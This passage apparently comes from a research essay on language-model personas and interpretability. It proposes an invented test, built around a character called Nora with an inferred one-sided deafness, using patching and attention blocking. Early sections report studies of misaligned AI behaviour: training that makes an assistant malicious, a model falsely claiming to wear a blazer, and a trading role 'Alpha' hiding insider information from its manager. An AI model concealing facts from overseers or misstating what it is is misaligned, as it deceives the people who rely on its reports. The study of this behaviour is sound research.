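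Descriptions of AI systems in training text can affect the default assistant too. In 2026, Tice and others increased the share of text that describes AI behaving badly, and the finished assistant behaved worse. Increasing the share that describes AI behaving well made it behave better.

### Whole characters or one broad direction

According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a user is talking to a character in a story that the AI generates. In the more detailed account by Marks and colleagues, a model first learns to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Each example in that later training is evidence about what the assistant is like. Someone who slips flaws into code without being asked is more likely to be malicious, so training on such examples makes the assistant more malicious in general. Flawed code supplied on request is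 weaker evidence of malice, because the assistant may just be following instructions.

A simpler explanation, which doesn't require a character, is that training pushes the model along one broad direction, perhaps from good conduct to bad, and many traits change together because they share that direction. The strong effect of OpenAI's single feature fits this explanation well. The explanation is also compatible with the finding that training on flawed code is harmless when the user asked for such code. If the request already makes flawed code likely, training should push the model less in any direction.

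Two results are harder to explain with one direction. Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant on their axis, but a model gives more harmful answers when it plays the demon. So the axis alone doesn't determine how a persona behaves. A shift from good to bad also doesn't explain why a model trained on archaic bird names gives a lower number of American states. A general direction for old-fashioned writing might explain it, though, so this result doesn't require a nineteenth-century character either.

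Several directions together could describe a character's manner quite well, which makes the two views more similar. To tell them apart, researchers would need traits that occur together in only one character. They could train a model on documents about an invented woman who is vegetarian, collects clocks and is afraid of dogs. They could then train the assistant to express only her views on meat. If the assistant also began to express a fear of dogs, the model would have selected the whole character, because no broad direction connects vegetarianism with a fear of dogs.

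Marks and colleagues go further than the evidence when they write that the model must maintain a psychological model of the assistant, including its goals and beliefs. Their own examples include cases where the model contradicts settled facts about the assistant. In one, a Claude model running vending machines promised to bring a customer's order itself and claimed to be wearing a blazer and tie. Marks and colleagues plausibly see this as a sign that the model draws on human characters. But the assistant is a computer program, so it can't wear a blazer, and saying that it does is much like having Mary order a cheeseburger.

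Marks and colleagues also discuss a model that said 3 + 5 = 8 was incorrect and then said it was correct. They suggest it was trying to portray a consistent person but failing. If every lapse counts as a poor portrayal, it is hard to see what would count against the theory. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains, and they warn that features reused from early training may be the easiest for researchers to interpret, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Jack Lindsey, one of Marks's two co-authors, also co-wrote *The Assistant Axis*, so two of the main sources for this view aren't fully independent.

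### Whether a role's aims guide its answers

The same aim should lead a character to act differently when circumstances change. Shkolnikov tested this with a role called Alpha, a trading system that has used secret information about a merger. Its manager later asks whether it had inside information. Some prompts gave Alpha the aim of maximising its returns. Depending on the prompt, hiding the truth would either protect the profit or forfeit it.

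If the models were reasoning from Alpha's aim, the aim should have made them hide the truth more often when doing so protected the profit and less often when it lost the profit. With one form of the question, the aim raised Gemma's preference for hiding the truth by 12 percentage points when hiding it was profitable and by 3 when it cost money. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. The aim didn't reduce the preference for hiding the truth when this cost money in any version of the test. It seems to have made the models somewhat more secretive in general, as a change of manner would, although the larger increases when secrecy was profitable suggest that the models may have reasoned from the aim to some extent. Shkolnikov treats the comparison as exploratory because separate checks showed that the models hadn't reliably registered what hiding the truth would earn or cost.

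## A test for one character in one long text

A single test can combine the methods from the earlier sections. Nobody has run the one below, and its characters and scores are invented for illustration.

Nora is a new character in a story of 60,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel. The narrator never says that she is deaf in her left ear, but one passage of about 300 tokens near the beginning shows it. At a noisy dinner, the man on her left tells her a joke and she goes on buttering her bread. She then changes chairs so that he is on her right, and when he quietly asks for the salt, she passes it at once. Nora appears often after that, but nothing else in the story depends on her hearing. All the evidence has to be in one passage because a later step of the test hides that passage from the model.

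In the minimal pair, the passage has the same people and the same number of tokens, but Nora laughs at the joke and changes chairs to get out of a draught. The rest of the story is identical.

The story ends with one of twelve short scenes, followed by a yes-or-no question. Six of the questions depend on Nora's hearing.

| Final scene | Question | Deaf in left ear | Minimal pair |
|---|---|---|---|
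| On a loud train, a friend on Nora's left murmurs the name of their stop, then falls asleep | Does Nora know where to get off? | No | Yes |
| Nora is reading in bed with her right ear pressed into the pillow when a kettle whistles softly downstairs | Does she go down to it? | No | Yes |
| A neighbour is snoring, and Nora puts her only earplug in her right ear | Does the plug shut out the noise? | Yes | No |
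| Nora's headphones play her favourite singer's voice on the left side only | Does she recognise the singer? | No | Yes |
| In a loud restaurant, Nora's sister, on her left, has to phone the baker about Nora's surprise cake | Does her sister phone from the table? | Yes | No |
| In a crowded bar, a man on Nora's left insults her under his breath | Does she go on chatting happily? | Yes | No |

A person with one deaf ear can still follow most of what people say on that side in a quiet room, so each scene needs background noise, a very quiet voice or something that stops the character from using the right ear. Half of the correct answers are yes and half are no in both versions, so a model that always outputs "yes" gets only half of them right.

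The other six are control questions. They depend on different facts about Nora, such as her ability to read Portuguese, and should be about as hard as the hearing questions. The researchers ask each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that the model can't use its answer to one question when answering the next. Human readers should check beforehand that the passage and the scenes determine each answer.

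### Four changes to the story

If the model gives the same six answers in both versions, there is no sign that it has picked up the trait. If the answers differ as they should, four changes to the story help explain why. The predictions for surface consistency, retrieval on demand and a maintained state are based on the earlier table.

*Renaming* gives Nora another name throughout the text, perhaps one from a different culture. Surface consistency predicts that the model's answers will change if the old name had helped it answer, while retrieval and a maintained state both predict no change.

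*Greater distance* moves the passage from 1,000 tokens before the final scene to 20,000 and then 55,000, without changing the story's length. Surface consistency predicts that the answers will drift towards those for the minimal pair, and a maintained state predicts little change. Retrieval predicts errors whenever attention misses the passage, which could happen often here. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) examined attention in Mistral 7B, a small open model, on stretches of 2,048 tokens. Attention to distant tokens depended on exact word matches, so a question about "the pet" didn't draw attention to a distant passage about "the cat". A scene about a whistling kettle shares little with the dinner passage except Nora's name, so a model like this would have to rely mainly on her name to find the passage.

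The rival test adds a second character, Piet, who is deaf in his right ear and shows it in a similar passage of his own. The researchers run the six scenes again with Piet in Nora's place. He hears well on his left, so the correct answers for him are those in the minimal pair. Surface consistency predicts similar answers for both characters. Retrieval predicts mostly correct answers with occasional mix-ups, especially if the two passages are close together. A maintained state predicts correct answers for both, unless the model first recorded the wrong ear for Nora, in which case it should get all six of her answers wrong.

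In *A later cure*, Nora has an operation two-thirds of the way through the text, after which she catches a whisper on her left. The correct answers are then the same as for the minimal pair. Surface consistency predicts no orderly change, and the hospital vocabulary might even strengthen the association with deafness. Retrieval predicts that the old and new passages compete, so some answers may change while others don't. A maintained state predicts that all six answers change. The researchers should also repeat the questions about Piet after Nora's operation. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* describes a removal tag that suppressed an object in every box, so a model that handled cures in the same way might treat Piet as cured too.

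*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) tested a much simpler kind of change. Models read corrections such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." and then completed "To confirm, the meeting is on". In eight of nine open models, the old day still influenced the completion. The odds of "Thursday" over "Monday" were about 1.8 to 10 times as high as in a control text where Thursday was the day of a dinner instead. If an explicit correction in the next sentence doesn't remove the old value's influence, a cure that the reader has to infer probably won't either.

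### Joint consistency

A score for each question doesn't show whether the six answers fit together. *Joint consistency* is the share of stories in which the model gets all six hearing questions right:

J = number of stories with all six right ÷ number of stories

Some image benchmarks use a similarly strict score. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) reports group accuracy, which counts a whole group as wrong if the model gets any pair of answers in it wrong. Each story adds only one success or failure to *J*, so the test needs many stories with different plots and characters. With 200 stories, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points when *J* is near 50%.

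Suppose the model gets each hearing question right in 90% of stories. If its errors are independent of one another, then

J = 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

With the same accuracy, joint consistency could still range from 40%, if no story has more than one error, to 90%, if all the errors fall in the same tenth of the stories. A figure well above 53% means that errors cluster in the same stories. This would happen if all six answers depended on one inference, that Nora hears nothing on her left, because a model that missed it should get all six wrong.

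Stories that vary in difficulty can produce the same pattern. Suppose the model makes no mistakes on three-quarters of the stories because they are easy, and on the rest it gets each question right 60% of the time, independently. Its average accuracy is still 90%, and its joint consistency is about 76%, even though the answers have no common source.

The control questions help detect this. If some stories are harder to follow, errors on the control questions should cluster in those stories too. The researchers can also build mixed sets of three hearing questions and three control questions from each story. If general difficulty explains the result and the questions are equally hard, the model should get all six questions right about as often in a mixed set as in the hearing set. But the control questions can't detect differences in how clear the dinner passage is, and a vague passage makes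 six separate inferences harder at once. Human ratings of clarity can reduce this problem but not remove it.

The questions also have to be hard enough. At 99% accuracy, joint consistency is 94% even if errors are independent, so a common source could raise it only slightly.

Even with all these controls, a high score can't distinguish retrieval from a maintained state. A model could give the same six answers by returning to the dinner passage for each question and drawing the same conclusion from it, or by recording Nora's deafness as it read and using that record each time.

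### Patching the trait

The next steps require access to the model's activations. The researchers run the model on both versions and copy some activations from the run with the deaf Nora into the run on the minimal pair. They shouldn't copy the dinner passage's activations at every layer and then recompute everything after the passage, because that would amount to giving the model the other story.

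A more informative place to patch is Nora's name in the last chapter before the final scene, where the words are the same in both versions. Prakash and colleagues also copied activations only between identical tokens. If the model uses a record of the trait at these mentions, the patch should change all six hearing answers to those for a deaf Nora and leave the six control answers unchanged. If only the answers about the train and bar scenes change, the patch may have transferred something narrower, such as a tendency to miss remarks. If the control answers also change, the patch has altered more than her hearing.

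In the stories with Piet, the researchers can swap the two characters' activations instead of importing new ones. Bogdan and Lindsey swapped characters in their lists so that the trait stayed in the prompt and only its owner changed. A successful patch still has to pass the earlier checks for misleading directions and unnatural activations.

A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the trait might be stored at other tokens. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) tested how well the preceding text could be reconstructed from a single token's activations. Reconstruction worked best from punctuation and small words such as "the", and worst from nouns and adjectives, so the researchers should also patch the full stops and small words in sentences about Nora.

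### Hiding the passage from the final scene

Patching can show that the model uses information stored at later mentions of Nora, but not whether it normally relies on that information or attends directly to the dinner passage. To find out, the researchers can block the model's direct attention to the passage while it processes the final scene.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, call this method *attention knockout*. The weight that token *r* gives to an earlier token *c* depends on a score *s* and a mask *m*:

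weight(r, c) = exp(s_rc + m_rc) ÷ Σₖ exp(s_rk + m_rk)

The mask is normally 0 for earlier tokens. Setting it to −∞ makes the weight zero, so no information passes from *c* to *r* in that layer. Geva and colleagues used sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the subject is "Beats Music" and the right continuation is "Apple". They blocked the last token's attention to the subject over several neighbouring layers at a time. Doing this in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

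Nora's story needs two versions of the block, both in every layer:

- The *narrow block* stops the final scene and the question from attending to the dinner passage. All the tokens in between have already read it as usual.
- The *full block* stops every token after the passage from attending to it.

Under the full block, the model should no longer answer as if Nora were deaf. If it still does, something else in the story reveals that she is, and the researchers have to rewrite it. If the model answers as if she were deaf under the narrow block but not under the full one, the tokens in between carry information about her deafness. If the narrow block alone stops it from answering that way, the model was relying on the passage itself.

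Published results include both patterns. In six of Ding's nine models, blocking the answer's attention to the corrected statement left the old value's influence intact, while blocking all later tokens' attention to the statement removed it. In the other three, including Llama 3.1 70B, blocking only the answer's attention at least halved the influence. *What's in the Image?* (2024) gives an example with pictures. A model that couldn't attend to a picture while it wrote a description still scored 0.4 on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, because the prompt's tokens already carried information from the picture. Blocking the prompt's attention to the picture instead made the model fail completely.

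The numbers a model stores for later tokens can even carry a fact into a new prompt that never states it. When a model reads a text, it stores numbers for each token in a *key-value cache*, which attention uses when the model processes later tokens. In *KV-Repurpose*, Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026) gave GPT-OSS-120B a sentence stating the user's family name, followed by a document. They then reused only the document's cache in a new prompt, without the sentence, and asked for the name. The model gave the right name at least once in three attempts for 35 of 100 names, and never did so when the original prompt had contained no name. However, a stated name is much simpler than a trait that the model has to infer.

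### Faults of attention blocking

Blocking also changes how the model reads the rest of the text. The attention that would have gone to the blocked tokens goes to other tokens instead, as *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) notes. If the dinner passage had received 20% of a head's attention, blocking it raises the weight on every other token by a quarter. *MomentKV* (2026) describes the same effect when a program deletes parts of the cache to save memory. Wrong answers after a block could therefore come from this shift in attention.

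The basic control is to block an equally long passage that has nothing to do with Nora's hearing. Abhinandan and colleagues used a similar control on a model that answers questions about pictures. When the question came after the picture, blocking the answer's attention to it lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. Blocking a random piece of text of the same size lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. For Nora, the control passage should also receive about as much attention as the dinner passage, since blocking text that gets little attention has little effect. Blocking many such passages, one at a time, would show how much the answers vary by chance.

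The choice of layers and links also matters. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) describes blocking links in four consecutive layers or in all layers, and blocking other kinds of links in the same layers as a control. Blocking links in only a few layers could miss Nora's trait because the model may retrieve it in a different layer.

Abhinandan and colleagues warn that information can still reach the answer through the tokens in between. Researchers want to detect that effect here, though it would be a weakness if they were trying to remove all access to the passage. They still have to find out where the information is, because the full stop at the end of the passage might hold a summary. If the model uses that summary when it processes the final scene, it is still retrieving the trait on demand.

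*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) shows why this matters. Its stories contain sentences about several people's preferences, such as "John loves parties." Changing the activations at the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of changing those at the phrases before them. When 22 irrelevant tokens followed each phrase, the ratio rose to 1.15. The model seemed to rely more on the summaries at the full stops as the original words became more distant. However, 22 tokens is very short compared with Nora's story.

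The researchers should therefore extend the narrow block to the next 100 tokens after the passage, then 1,000, and so on up to the last chapter. For the largest blocks, the story has no irrelevant passage of equal length to serve as a control. The researchers can then combine two caches instead of hiding text, taking the activations for everything before the last chapter from the minimal pair and those for the last chapter from the version in which Nora is deaf. If the model still answers as if she were deaf, the last chapter's activations carry information about the trait.

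Ding exchanged activations in a similar way on sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", where readers at first think that the man hunted the deer. Traces of this misreading affected the models' later sentences. Replacing the activations at "the deer" with those from a version with a comma after "hunted" reduced the effect to about 37% on average, and almost to zero in the two largest models. Replacing the activations at "ran into the woods" left the effect largely intact. The models therefore drew on the misreading from the words where it first arose when producing later text, even though the rest of the sentence had corrected it.

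Attention blocking also works only on models with ordinary attention. Mamba passes information along the text without attention, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) found it difficult to block the path between two particular tokens in it.

### What the results would show

Researchers can run all the behavioural tests on a closed model, whose developer gives no access to its activations. They may also be able to read the probabilities of the answers, as Muchovej and colleagues did with GPT-4o, but they can't patch activations or block attention. Deleting the dinner passage from the prompt can't replace the narrow block, because the model would then read the rest of the story without having seen that passage. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, it might infer Nora's deafness only then, so even perfect answers wouldn't show what it had recorded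 while reading.

| Outcome | Conclusion | Possible on closed models? |
|---|---|---|
| The hearing answers are the same in the story and its minimal pair | No evidence that the model picked up the trait | Yes |
| The model answers for Piet as it does for Nora | Surface consistency, or a failure to bind the trait to the right person | Yes |
| Most hearing answers are right, but joint consistency is no higher than independent errors would give | No evidence of a common source | Yes |
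| Joint consistency is clearly higher, and neither story difficulty nor the clarity of the passage explains it | Probably a common source, which could be retrieval or a maintained state | Yes |
| After the cure, only some of the six answers change | The model doesn't consistently use one up-to-date state | Yes |
| Patching later mentions of Nora changes all six hearing answers and none of the control answers | The model can use a representation of the trait at those mentions | No |
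| The narrow block removes the trait from the answers, and blocking irrelevant passages doesn't | Retrieval on demand from the passage | No |
| The answers survive the narrow block, but not its extension to the tokens just after the passage | Retrieval on demand from a summary stored near the passage | No |
| With the combined caches, the last chapter alone makes the model answer as if Nora were deaf | Later tokens carry the trait, but the model may not update it | No |
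| The last chapter alone is enough both before and after the cure, and all six answers change with the cure | Strong evidence of a maintained state for this trait | No |
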